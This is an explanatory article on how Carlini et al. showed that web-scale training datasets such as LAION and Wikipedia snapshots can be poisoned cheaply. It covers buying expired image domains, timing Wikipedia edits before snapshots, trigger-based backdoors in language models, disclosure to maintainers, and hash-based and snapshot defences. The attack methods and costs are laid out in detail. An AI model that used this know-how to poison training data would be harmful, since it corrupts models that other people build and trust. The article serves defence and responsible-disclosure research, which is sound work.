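# Disclosing dataset poisoning to LAION and other dataset maintainers: the case of Carlini et al. (2023)

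## The flaw, the datasets and the practice of warning before publishing

Data poisoning means deliberately altering a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), by nine researchers from Google, ETH Zurich, NVIDIA and the security company Robust Intelligence, showed that an outsider with very little money could poison ten widely used datasets. It described two attacks, one on collections of images and the other on copies of Wikipedia, and proposed defences against both. The team warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, as well as researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, before the paper went online on 20 February 2023. A revised version appeared in May 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a major academic conference in computer security.

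Researchers had long studied poisoning. Hundreds of papers assume that an attacker can alter the training data, and examine how much damage follows or how a defender might notice. Carlini and colleagues asked whether an outsider could get altered data into a real dataset in the first place. The amount need not be large. Models tolerate a good deal of random error in their training data, but earlier researchers had made them learn specific mistakes by altering as little as 0.001% of a large, unchecked dataset.

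### A dataset made of addresses

LAION-5B is a collection of about five billion captioned images from LAION, a non-profit research organisation. LAION publishes it as a list in which each line gives an image's web address and the text that accompanied it, but not the image itself. In a talk also titled *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini showed some lines from a list of this kind, one of which pairs an image address with the words "a very typical bus station".

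Maintainers distribute links instead of pictures for several reasons. The pictures behind LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes, which somebody would have to store and serve. Many show identifiable people, and many are under copyright, so handing out copies raises legal questions that a list of links mostly avoids. LAION's *FAQ* describes its datasets as "simply indexes to the internet". LAION downloaded the pictures, computed a numerical summary of each to score how well the caption fitted, and then discarded them, so it has no master copy that anyone could compare with a later download.

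A dataset in this form is called a distributed dataset, and its list of addresses is called the index. The maintainer is the person or organisation that publishes the index and can change it. The downloader is a program, often written by a third party, that fetches whatever each address in the index returns. LAION recommends one called img2dataset. The user, who may be a student or a large company, runs the downloader and trains a model on the result. Two users who do this a year apart will get somewhat different pictures under the same dataset name, without being notified of the difference.

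### Two ways to tamper

Suppose an index from 2021 contains the address harbour-photos.example/gull.jpg, with the caption "a gull on a fishing boat". When the maintainer's software visited that address, it found a picture of a gull. The site belonged to a hobbyist who, like every domain holder, leased the name and had to keep renewing it. In 2023 the hobbyist stops paying, the lease lapses, and a stranger buys the name. The stranger now decides what the address returns, so everyone who later downloads the dataset receives the stranger's picture with the old caption, even though the index has not changed.

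Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different things at the same address. An attacker who buys a domain cannot change the captions or add lines to the index, but the captions are public, so the attacker can look for domains whose captions suit the purpose. The attacker can then hold the domain and wait, without knowing when anyone will download the images. Users who downloaded their copy before the sale keep the original image.

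Buying a lapsed domain to exploit the trust still attached to it is a familiar attack. It has been used with former bank domains and with domains from which other websites were still loading code. An attacker could also create a split view by breaking into a live website or altering unencrypted traffic on its way to the user, but Carlini et al. studied only the ordinary case in which a registration expires and anyone can take over the domain.

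Their second attack, frontrunning poisoning, targets content that an attacker can change for only a few minutes. Anybody can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, so a false edit made at a random moment is unlikely to reach a training set. But Wikipedia forbids automated crawling, so model developers use the snapshots it offers, which are saved copies of the whole encyclopedia at a given time. These snapshots are an important source of training data for language models. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early model.

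Suppose someone edits the article on a small town to say that its river flows north instead of south, just before the snapshot process copies the article. An editor corrects the mistake ten minutes later. Readers of the site now see the right direction, but the snapshot and every dataset built from it keep the wrong one. As Carlini put it, "Snapshots turn temporary vandalism into a permanent part of the record". The weakness is that the process is predictable, so an attacker can time an edit to be copied before volunteers correct it.

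The standard defence against someone replacing an image after a dataset lists its address is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any byte of the file changes. SHA-256, a common kind, turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. If the maintainer publishes the hash of the original image beside its address, a downloader can compute the hash of the file they receive and discard the file if the two differ. None of the recent datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined offered such a check on the images themselves. A hash doesn't help when someone adds a false edit to an article before Wikimedia copies it, because the edit is already in the snapshot before anyone computes the hash. To prevent that, Wikimedia would have to change when it copies articles, or give editors time to correct them before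 a snapshot becomes final.

### Warning before publishing

A researcher who finds a flaw of this kind has to decide whom to tell, and in what order. Software security has a settled practice called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, so that they have time to act. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has organised such exchanges since 1988. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes the usual course. The finder reports the flaw to the vendor and suggests a timetable, the two negotiate, sometimes with CERT/CC as an intermediary, and they publish together on the agreed date. If they cannot agree, the finder may publish everything alone.

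Warning before publishing is a compromise between permanent silence and immediate publication. Permanent silence is hard to defend because users have a right to know that a product is unsafe and how its vendor responded. But immediate publication helps attackers while, as CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) points out, the people running the product may have no means of protecting themselves. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, cites some research in which disclosure by third parties improved security and greatly sped up the release of patches. Many people, including Carlini and his co-authors, call the practice "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC prefers "coordinated" because it thinks "responsible" steers the conversation towards who is behaving well or badly.

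People have long disagreed about how much time a vendor should get to fix a flaw before it is published, and the question remains unsettled. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, set a limit of 90 days. MacRumors reported in *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) that the team had published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products when the companies missed that deadline, and that after the resulting controversy it added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch.

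Since then, however, two organisations have announced shorter deadlines. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November 2026 that Project Zero would drop its grace periods and cut the limit to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Her main reason is that language models help attackers find the same flaws independently, so flaws stay secret for less time. Vendors objected that a sudden cut would expose users to unfixed flaws, would put flaws reported under the policy ahead of more serious ones, and might lead some companies to stop trying to meet the deadline. Project Zero therefore phased in the change. On 16 November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) replaced a 90-day window with 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in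 the age of Vulnpocalypse*, a post for the software company Red Hat, had argued in October that the speed of AI cannot override the need for a process that people run and trust.

Part of this reasoning fits datasets quite well. Noticing that a domain in a public index was for sale took no special skill even in 2022, and someone with worse intentions could have noticed it too. The reasoning fits less well where Anthropic relies on models to help write the fixes, because a model cannot recover an original image that nobody kept.

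Machine learning had no comparable custom of warning before publishing. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and two colleagues (2020), all from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, wrote that researchers who study attacks on learning algorithms work under "what might be called a zero notification paradigm", meaning that they publish without first telling the people who build or use the algorithm. Some security researchers do the same on principle, but it is not the norm in most of that field. Spring and his colleagues expected the two practices to conflict and declined to predict which would prevail.

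Carelessness may be part of the reason for this, but often there is no one to notify. CERT/CC gives the example of a weakness shared by all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. The inventors of the method cannot repair other people's products, and no register lists the products that use it. Real attacks were also rare, which made warnings seem less urgent. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reported that, as of September 2022, the main US database of software vulnerabilities had only one entry about a flaw in a machine-learning model. It also warned that, without disclosure norms, an organisation may prefer not to learn about its own weaknesses.

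In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) had already asked whether the AI community should have a norm of warning affected parties before publication and, if so, whom a researcher should notify, how much notice is enough and what the equivalent of a patch is. They also raised the possibility that everyone should presume AI systems to be vulnerable until proven secure, which would make private warnings pointless. Hyrum Anderson, one of the 26 authors, was later among the nine who wrote to the dataset maintainers.

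### How a dataset differs from a software product

Flaws in datasets are in some ways easier to disclose than flaws in algorithms. An index usually has a named publisher to contact. The fault is also easy to state, because a downloaded file either matches the original or does not, while for a model, *FLARE-AI* notes, there is often no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state. However, datasets lack several things that ordinary software has and that coordinated disclosure assumes.

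Unlike software vendors, dataset maintainers have no mechanism for updating copies already in use. Even for software, CERT/CC stresses that issuing an update is a step in the middle of the process, because customers still have to install it. A dataset maintainer may not know who has a copy, since the pictures came straight from thousands of websites and never passed through the maintainer's servers. LAION says, of requests to remove personal data, that it cannot act on past releases that circulate through file-sharing networks, and the same must hold for a security fix. Correcting the index protects later downloads but does not clean a poisoned copy or a model already trained on one.

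Someone who finds a flaw in a dataset may also have no obvious person to report it to. Large software companies have staff who handle such reports, but many datasets began as part of a research project and have no security contact. The oldest of the ten datasets in this case, a set of celebrity faces called PubFig, dates from 2010. However, CERT/CC often meets small or new software vendors who are just as unprepared and are surprised to hear from a researcher.

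The most awkward difference is that the fault lies partly outside the dataset. In the example of the gull, the hobbyist let a registration lapse, which any owner may do. The maintainer had listed an address that was accurate at the time, and the downloader fetched the file at that address. No maintainer can stop websites from changing hands, and no website owner has agreed to keep a picture in place for people training models. The maintainer can publish a hash for each picture, but that helps only if whoever writes the downloader makes the program check it.

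## Proving the flaw without harm and finding whom to tell

A maintainer who hears that strangers could poison a dataset will want to know whether the attack works, what it costs and whether anyone still downloads the data. Carrying out the attack would answer these questions but also put false images into other people's models, so Carlini and his co-authors tested it in parts. They bought real domains but served no images from them, and they trained a model on poisoned images that they kept on their own computers. For Wikipedia, they worked from the public edit history and made no edits.

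### Buying the domains

To find domains for sale, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in each index in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also had it for sale. They left out domains that speculators already held, because buying those is slow and expensive. For each of the ten datasets, they bought six domains: the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random.

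For only 60 dollars a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the 408 million images it lists. That is roughly 0.15 cents per image. For 1,000 dollars, the share rises to 0.05%, or about 200,000 images. A larger budget buys fewer images per dollar because an attacker would buy the best bargains first.

| Dataset | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Downloads per month (at least) |
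|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 33 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
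| PubFig | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

These figures come from the 2024 version of the paper, except the download count for Conceptual 12M, which comes from the 2023 version. The body text of the 2024 version also gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79% for "a modest budget", but that range is for the $10,000 budget in the 2023 version.

Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have had time to lapse, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, while the team was still working, and that day $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some of the earliest domains had expired before they published the index.

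### Safeguards on the purchased domains

The team's server answered every image request with a 404, the standard "not found" code. The researchers had checked that the usual download programs skip an image when they receive a 404. The domains would have returned no images if they had stayed unsold, so the purchases didn't deprive users of any. In a talk, Carlini showed the server's program as a few lines of code, including a setting for whether he felt evil that day, which was fixed at "False". He told anyone who had downloaded one of the datasets in the previous six months that "you have trusted me not to poison you".

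A notice on each domain's home page described a study of how datasets change over time and how many people still request the images. It offered to return the domain to its former owner and gave an email address, but nobody wrote to it. The notice did not mention poisoning, so it revealed little to any attacker who read it. In it the researchers also promised to delete their logs and to let the domains expire when the study ended. That was considerate to former owners, but it also put the domains back on the market, where an attacker might buy them.

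The server recorded the time of each request, the full web address requested, the technical headers and a hash of the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. The hashes let the team see when two requests came from the same connection without storing the IP address itself. This protects privacy only modestly, because anyone with the log could hash all four billion or so older-style IP addresses and look for matches, unless the team had mixed in a secret value. The team doesn't say whether it did.

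The two versions of the paper describe the ethics review differently. In the 2023 version, Carlini and colleagues wrote that ETH Zurich's review board, which checks research involving people, had deemed the study "exempt". They added that Google has no such board, but that its experts in ethics, law, privacy, security and several other areas had reviewed the plan. The 2024 version mentions an exemption from "our institution's IRB", without naming the institution, and omits Google's internal review. The earlier version is a better model for other researchers, because a university board judges mainly the risk to the people under study, and the greater risks here were to dataset users and the companies involved.

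### Counting downloads

An attacker gains nothing from owning an address that nobody requests, so the team also had to show that people still downloaded these datasets. Carlini called the domains a "telescope" for this purpose. The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from search engines and other automated visitors. To pick out the dataset downloads, Carlini and colleagues applied two filters to each IP address over a period of time:

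- Recall: the address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the team's domains, including at least one from each of the six.
- Precision: at least half of all its requests to the team's domains were for images in that dataset.

The precision filter excludes search engines that crawl everything on a domain, and the recall filter excludes people who follow a stray link. For CC-3M, 2,401 IP addresses requested images in a typical month. Of these, 2,007 passed the precision filter, 70 passed the recall filter and 64 passed both. Most of the visitors who passed the filters for Conceptual 12M also requested images in exactly the order of the index. Because that order is random, this is hard to explain unless they were working through the index.

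The filters probably miss some downloads. They count only downloads made from a single IP address, so they miss anyone who spreads the work over many machines. They also exclude people who download only part of a dataset, which is common with the largest ones.

The authors report more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. Their figures are not fully consistent. The monthly minimums in the table add up to about 690 over six months, and the authors do not explain why 64 IP addresses for CC-3M become "at least 29" downloads. They also say the server ran for six months in the 2023 version and twelve in the 2024 version, but give the same total of 800 in both. Even the lowest reading leaves hundreds of downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, so the main finding still holds.

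### Testing the damage on a private copy

Controlling 0.01% of a dataset matters only if so few images can change a model. Earlier experiments had succeeded with about that share, but they used datasets of 3 million images and an attacker who could rewrite the captions, which someone who buys a domain cannot do.

Carlini and colleagues tested this harder case on their own copy of LAION-400M. They trained a version of CLIP, a model that learns which captions go with which pictures. To try to make it mistake a chosen picture for an apple, they selected 1,000 captions containing the word "apple" whose images were on domains that were for sale, and replaced all those images with the chosen picture. They did this for ten objects, each with its own picture. For another ten harmless pictures, they used captions that LAION had labelled unsafe, to try to make the safety filter of the image generator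 Stable Diffusion flag the pictures as indecent. The filter uses CLIP to compare pictures with forbidden concepts. For each of the two aims, they picked domains that would have cost no more than $1,000 in total.

The object attack worked on six of its ten target pictures and the filter attack on nine of ten. These success rates are rough, because training such a model is expensive and the team ran all twenty attacks in a single training run. Each attack changed the model's output for one particular picture and did not make it worse at recognising apples in general. Still, 1,000 images are only 0.00025% of LAION-400M, far fewer than the 40,000 that 60 dollars would buy. The cheapest 40,000 would not necessarily have the right captions, however, so the larger budget is a fairer guide to the cost of a targeted attack.

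Later research on language models suggests that a percentage may be the wrong measure. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data containing poisoned documents. About 250 were enough to make a model of any of these sizes produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. If the same holds for other kinds of model and other attacks, diluting the poison in a larger dataset offers little protection. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the experiment did not cover models trained on images and captions.

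### Looking for earlier attacks

Anyone could have bought these domains for years, so someone might already have used them in an attack. Carlini and colleagues searched two of the ten datasets for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now returned different images. In CC-3M, for which they had the original pictures, they found one such domain among those hosting more than ten images. A speculator had bought it and was returning an advertisement for every image request. A stricter comparison found two more candidates, but both owners had let their registration lapse, then recovered it and re-encoded the images.

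LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original images. The team compared numerical summaries of them instead and found that about 183 million had changed by August 2022, across 4.2 million domains. They inspected a few thousand of those domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious.

This result is reassuring about large attacks but is weak evidence about small ones. The local experiment needed only 1,000 images per target, and an attacker could spread those over domains that never came up in a sample of a few thousand. The search also left out the other eight datasets. The result still supports a private warning, because a maintainer who knew an attack was under way would have had reason to alert users at once.

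### Estimating the Wikipedia attack without editing

The most accurate way to measure the Wikipedia attack would have been to insert false edits and count how many reached a snapshot. Carlini and colleagues thought this unethical because volunteers would have had to clean up the edits, so they estimated the result from public records instead.

An attacker has to know when the snapshot will reach a given article. Wikimedia copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month, which took nearly a day, and published the start time. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in numerical order at a steady pace, so an article copied five hours after the start last time would be copied about five hours after the start this time. Nobody publishes exactly when each article was copied, but the edit history shows which edits made it into the last snapshot and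 which came too late. By comparing neighbouring articles, the team could narrow the time down to within about half an hour. Predicting the next snapshot added roughly another half hour of error.

The attacker also needs the edit to survive until the copy is made. The team examined 18 months of edits and used editors' comments to identify reversals. About 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the preceding edit.

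To combine the two, the researchers calculated the share of false edits that would reach the snapshot if the attacker made each one at a fixed offset *a* from the predicted time:

A(a) = average over all articles of (1 − p) × s

Here *p* is the probability that an editor removes the false edit before the latest time the snapshot could have copied the article, and *s* is 1 if the attacker edits before the earliest such time and 0 otherwise. The formula is deliberately strict, because it requires the attacker to edit before the earliest possible copy and the edit to survive until the latest. With the best choice of *a*, the result is 6.5%.

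The 6.5% figure is more useful as the chance that a single false edit ends up in a snapshot than as the share of Wikipedia likely to be poisoned, because Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried to edit millions of articles. The chance for a single edit may be higher than 6.5%, since a determined attacker could repeat the edit each time someone reverses it. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the median across the editions studied was 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so an attacker can predict more precisely when an article will be copied.

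### Choosing the recipients

The team wrote to the maintainers of all ten datasets, who belonged to six separate groups. LAION publishes four of them, Google published the two Conceptual Captions collections, and the Korean company Kakao Brain made COYO-700M. The three face datasets came from separate academic groups. Five of the paper's nine authors worked at Google, so part of the disclosure went to colleagues, an advantage most outside researchers don't have.

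They also supplied a change to img2dataset, the downloader that LAION recommends. In the server logs, about three quarters of all requests carried img2dataset's default browser description, an old version of Firefox on Linux. By the minimum counts in the table, Google's two datasets accounted for a little over half of the downloads and LAION's four for about a fifth. Because img2dataset fetches images for many datasets, one change to it could reach more users than a change by Google or LAION to its own indexes, provided that the maintainers published hashes for it to check. The face datasets had no such shared downloader, because their users relied on scripts by different people.

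Wikimedia was the obvious recipient for the frontrunning attack, since it alone decides when and how to take its snapshots.

Carlini and colleagues thank five "dataset curators" in their acknowledgements for discussions about datasets and defences, but they do not list the people they contacted. Beer Changpinyo was the lead author of Conceptual 12M, and Saehoon Kim was one of the makers of COYO-700M. Ludwig Schmidt worked on LAION-5B, and Chris Albon led machine learning at Wikimedia. Romain Beaumont helped build LAION's datasets and also wrote img2dataset, so one conversation with him covered both an index and the main program for downloading it. None of the five represents the face datasets. The maintainers of those datasets may have replied without having much to discuss, or may not have replied.

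The team could not warn people who already held a copy, and the IP addresses, hashed to protect visitors' privacy, could not be used to contact them. Makers of derived datasets were also hard to find. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en, and correcting the parent index does not correct indexes that other people copied from it.

More surprisingly, Carlini and colleagues do not mention, in either version of their paper, warning Common Crawl or the makers of CC-100, a multilingual dataset built from it. Common Crawl is a non-profit archive that copies billions of web pages roughly every month and supplies text for many language models. In an appendix to the 2023 version, Carlini and colleagues explained that an attacker could buy a lapsed domain that the archive had visited before and wait for its crawler to return. They did not try this, for ethical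 reasons. They calculated that a megabyte of text would be a negligible part of the whole archive, but that if it got through the selection for CC-100, it could make up 9.1% of that dataset's text in Oromo, a language of East Africa. They may have felt they had no fix to offer, since Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare against and no editors to catch a false page.

### The missing timetable and later reporting schemes

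Carlini and colleagues document the technical part of the disclosure well but include almost none of the correspondence. They give no dates for the notices, mention no deadline and do not reproduce the messages. The first domain lookups were in May 2022 and the paper appeared in February 2023, so the maintainers may have had several months to respond or only a few days. Four of the nine authors were more explicit about a later case. According to Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, a team that included those four found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, told OpenAI privately and published after the standard 90 days.

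Cattell and colleagues propose a formal procedure for reporting flaws in AI models. The developer publishes a document stating the model's purpose and known limits. A reporter then submits examples of model behaviour that contradicts the document, and can appeal to an independent panel if the developer rejects the report. Such a panel might have helped if a dataset maintainer had refused to accept that expired domains were a problem. But the procedure defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour by a model, and LAION-400M is a list of web addresses, so someone reporting a flaw in it would have no model outputs to submit. Cattell and colleagues list datasets that change among the problems they have not solved, and give LAION-5B as an example.

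*FLARE-AI*, published in June 2026, comes closer to filling the gap in the record. It offers a single online form that lets a reporter send the same report to many developers, security agencies and databases. The form records a date, and reporters can list the intended recipients and say whether and when they plan to publish. Of the twelve existing systems its designers surveyed, only CERT/CC's and Google's asked about publication plans. A form like this would have given Carlini and his co-authors a dated account of each notice, although outsiders would have seen it only if the team chose to release it.

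FLARE-AI accepts reports of any kind of flaw, so it would accept one about a dataset. However, its automatic routing starts from the AI system that the reporter names and looks up that system's developer. It would not identify img2dataset as the tool that fetches the images for LAION-400M, or find the other datasets that copied part of LAION-400M's index. The designers leave flaws that spread through shared training data to future work, so for now a researcher with a similar finding would have to work out by hand whom to tell.

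## The fix the authors supplied and what it costs

The simplest way to stop strangers from replacing the pictures behind an index is to distribute the pictures themselves, as with YFCC100M, a large collection of Flickr photos and videos. Carlini and colleagues consider this unrealistic for most maintainers because of storage costs and legal risks. They recommend keeping the index and adding a hash of the picture to each line.

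### How the check works

The maintainer publishes a hash of each image beside its address and caption, and the user's downloader discards any file whose hash differs. In the gull example, the stranger who bought harbour-photos.example can still return a different picture, but its hash will not match, so the user loses that image rather than keeping a poisoned one.

Someone other than the maintainer can compute the hashes if they have an early copy of the images. Users still have to trust whoever publishes the hashes and the downloader that compares them.

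Carlini and his co-authors advised every maintainer to publish SHA-256 hashes. They also wrote an option to check hashes during downloads with img2dataset, the tool that made three quarters of the requests to their domains. For the datasets where they had the original images or something close, they put a backup of the hashes in a public Google Cloud storage bucket. The backup could help users of a dataset whose maintainer never responded. But the team does not say which datasets the backup covers or how long it will stay online, so anyone who relies on it should save a copy.

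### An option that users must turn on

The new hash check in Beaumont's *img2dataset* (2021) protects only people who turn it on, so Carlini and colleagues go too far when they write that it prevents their attack "for anyone using this tool". The tool's changelog, *HISTORY.md*, lists hash checking as new in version 1.41.0, with thanks to Carlini and Georgios Smyrnis. In the documentation for version 1.47.0, it is still off by default. Beaumont suggests it to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the images it discards are still good.

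To turn it on, the user has to enter the name of the column that holds the hashes and the kind of hash. Beaumont gives the right settings for LAION-5B, but LAION's page for the English part of its current dataset, on the hosting site Hugging Face, doesn't describe the data. A user who had not read Beaumont's instructions would have to look through the files for a suitable column.

Hashes do little if no program checks them. Two of the face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already included cryptographic hashes when the team began its work, but neither had an official downloader. The team examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one for each that could check the hashes. The FaceScrub script did so automatically, while PubFig users had to run a second script.

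By default, img2dataset computes a SHA-256 hash of every file it receives and saves it with the image's other details, but it doesn't compare the hash with anything. Someone who downloaded a dataset years ago can use the saved hashes to check that copy against a list published later, without downloading the images again. They couldn't do this from the pictures alone, because the tool normally shrinks each one to 256 by 256 pixels and the original file's hash can't be recovered from the smaller version. The list must use the same kind of hash, however, and Beaumont's example for LAION-5B uses MD5 rather than SHA-256.

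### What the check discards

The team measured the effect of checking on Conceptual Captions 3M (CC-3M in the table above) because they had the original files from a 2018 download. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those still matched their original hash. A user who turned on checking would therefore discard the other 1.8 million, about 62% of the live images, and keep a third of the original dataset.

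Nearly all of these changes were presumably innocent. A website also changes an image's hash when it compresses the image more heavily, crops it or uploads a sharper version. The team had searched this dataset for earlier attacks and found none. Going by the share in the table, an attacker with $1,000 could have controlled about 2,600 of the images. The check therefore discards nearly 700 images for each one that such an attacker could have replaced.

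Few people training a model would accept that loss to prevent an attack nobody has seen yet, which may be why the option is off by default. But CC-3M was five years old when the team made the comparison, and a younger dataset should lose less.

A perceptual hash would keep many more of the images. It typically reduces a picture to a coarse pattern of light and dark and turns the pattern into a short code, so a smaller or more compressed copy gets the same code or a similar one. Kakao Brain publishes such codes with COYO-700M. They work well for telling a resized picture from a different one, but an attacker can read the published code and make small adjustments to a poisoned picture until its code matches. This gradual approach doesn't work against SHA-256, because even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different hash.

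A perceptual hash would still make an attack take more work. To pair one picture with 1,000 captions, as in the apple experiment, an attacker would have to alter the picture to match a different hash each time, although a program could do most of this. The team concludes that defending against the attack without losing a lot of data will require new ideas, and leaves the study of looser checks to later research.

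To find earlier attacks, Carlini et al. looked for images that had changed on domains that had also changed owner. This test could also serve as one such check, although they do not propose it as a defence. Among CC-3M domains with more than ten images, it flagged one domain when they compared images by appearance and three when they compared exact hashes. A downloader that rejected only those images would lose very little data. However, the check would miss an attacker who broke into a website without buying the domain, and somebody would have to keep ownership records for millions of domains.

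### The hash is only as good as the copy behind it

A hash protects an image only against changes made after someone computes the hash. If the stranger had taken over the hobbyist's domain and replaced the picture before the maintainer computed the hash, the published hash would match the stranger's picture, and the downloader would accept that picture and reject the real gull.

The team's 2018 files largely avoid this problem for CC-3M, but LAION had kept no such copy. LAION (2024) dates its LAION-5B hashes to March 2023 in *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*, and many pictures had probably changed by then. In the older LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues had counted 175 million changed images by April 2022 and 183 million, about 45% of the dataset, by August. Hashes made from a fresh download in 2023 would match any changed images instead of the originals.

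Those counts may exaggerate the problem. The team counted an image as changed if the similarity between its numerical summary and LAION's fell below 0.99, where 1 means identical. The total rose by only 8 million between April and August, much less than it should have if websites had been altering their pictures at a steady rate. Some of the 175 million may therefore reflect differences in how LAION and the team processed the pictures. Even if only a tenth of the changes were real, that would be more than 17 million images.

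LAION does not say which copy of the pictures it hashed. It writes that the hashes cover "all the original LAION-5B images", but some of those would have disappeared before a fresh download in 2023, so it may have used an older copy. Beaumont, who helped build the dataset, records an undated download of all 5.8 billion images, which took seven days on ten machines. The documentation for an earlier release of his tool, *Easily turn a set of image urls to an image dataset*, shows that it computed an MD5 hash of every image by default. Hashes saved during a download in 2022 would be a better baseline than new ones from 2023. Using them would also explain why LAION mentions MD5 and SHA-1, a predecessor of SHA-256, when the team had recommended SHA-256. But LAION says that it computed the hashes in 2023 in response to the study, which suggests a separate effort.

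A maintainer working from a fresh download cannot compute hashes for images on expired domains, because those domains no longer return them. An attacker can buy these domains, so either the maintainer has to remove their entries from the index or the downloader has to reject every image that has no published hash.

A maintainer could discard fewer images by computing new hashes every year, but each new set would accept whatever the addresses returned that day, including any poison. Old hashes, such as those for CC-3M, give strong protection but discard most of the images, while newer ones keep more images but leave more time for someone to have tampered with them before the hashes were computed.

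### MD5 and SHA-256

LAION's use of MD5 gives almost no advantage to someone who buys a domain after LAION computed its hashes, although cryptographers advise against MD5 for most security purposes. The buyer would need a poisoned file with the same hash as a picture that somebody else chose. MD5 has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Trying that many files at a trillion a second would take about 10^19 years, and no publicly known shortcut makes the search practical.

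MD5 has a known weakness that lets one person prepare two different files with the same hash. Researchers demonstrated this in 2004, and an ordinary computer can now do it. This weakness helps only an attacker who controls the file before the maintainer computes the hash. They could put a harmless picture of a gull online, wait for the maintainer to hash it and then replace it with a poisoned image that has the same hash, which would pass the check.

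An attacker who already controls the address could also serve the poisoned picture from the start, but with two files the maintainer sees only the harmless one, which fits its caption and looks normal on inspection. SHA-1 has the same weakness, although exploiting it takes much more computation.

The danger seems small for LAION-5B, because an attacker would have had to prepare two files with the same MD5 hash before LAION announced any hashes. It is greater for a new dataset whose maintainer promises hashes in advance. There is little reason to accept that danger, because SHA-256 takes only 16 more bytes per image than MD5. For 5.5 billion images, that adds about 88 gigabytes, compared with 240 terabytes for the images in Beaumont's full download.

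### Two remedies for Wikipedia

Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikimedia make two changes to counter the frontrunning attack. With either change, a false edit would have to go unreverted for longer to become a permanent part of a snapshot.

The first fix is to copy articles in random order. An attacker would know when the snapshot starts but not when it will reach a particular article. The team estimates that editors take an average of 2.5 hours to reverse vandalism on English Wikipedia. If the snapshot takes 24 hours, the chance that it copies the article during those 2.5 hours is 2.5/24, or about 10%. Random order would therefore protect about 90% of articles.

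The 10% figure is higher than the team's estimate that 6.5% of false edits would succeed under the existing system, but the two are not comparable. The 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate of the attacker's success, while the 10% is closer to an upper limit, because a few edits that survive for days raise the average. The team did not calculate both cases by the same method, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

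Random order also helps less when a snapshot is short. With the same review time, a six-hour snapshot would protect only about 58% of articles, so Wikimedia would have to slow down the copying of smaller editions. The calculation also holds only if the attacker gives up after the first reversal. An attacker with many accounts could keep restoring the false edit until the snapshot reached the article.

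The second proposal is to copy the articles as usual but wait a day before releasing the snapshot. During that time, Wikimedia would correct the saved copy, accepting changes only from trusted moderators because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete accurate text. The team considers this proposal the more comprehensive remedy. By its figures, editors reverse 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would cut the share that remains from 50% to 10%.

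That comparison assumes an attacker who can edit five minutes before the copy. With the one-hour margin the team estimated, the hold would reduce the surviving share only from about 32% to 10%, a factor of about three. The percentages also leave out vandalism that nobody noticed, because the team derived them from edits that someone eventually reversed.

A day's delay seems minor for a snapshot that appears twice a month. But neither remedy helps much with articles that few people watch, or with language editions that have few moderators. They also would not stop someone from slowly introducing changes that look correct to a human reader but affect a model trained on the text.

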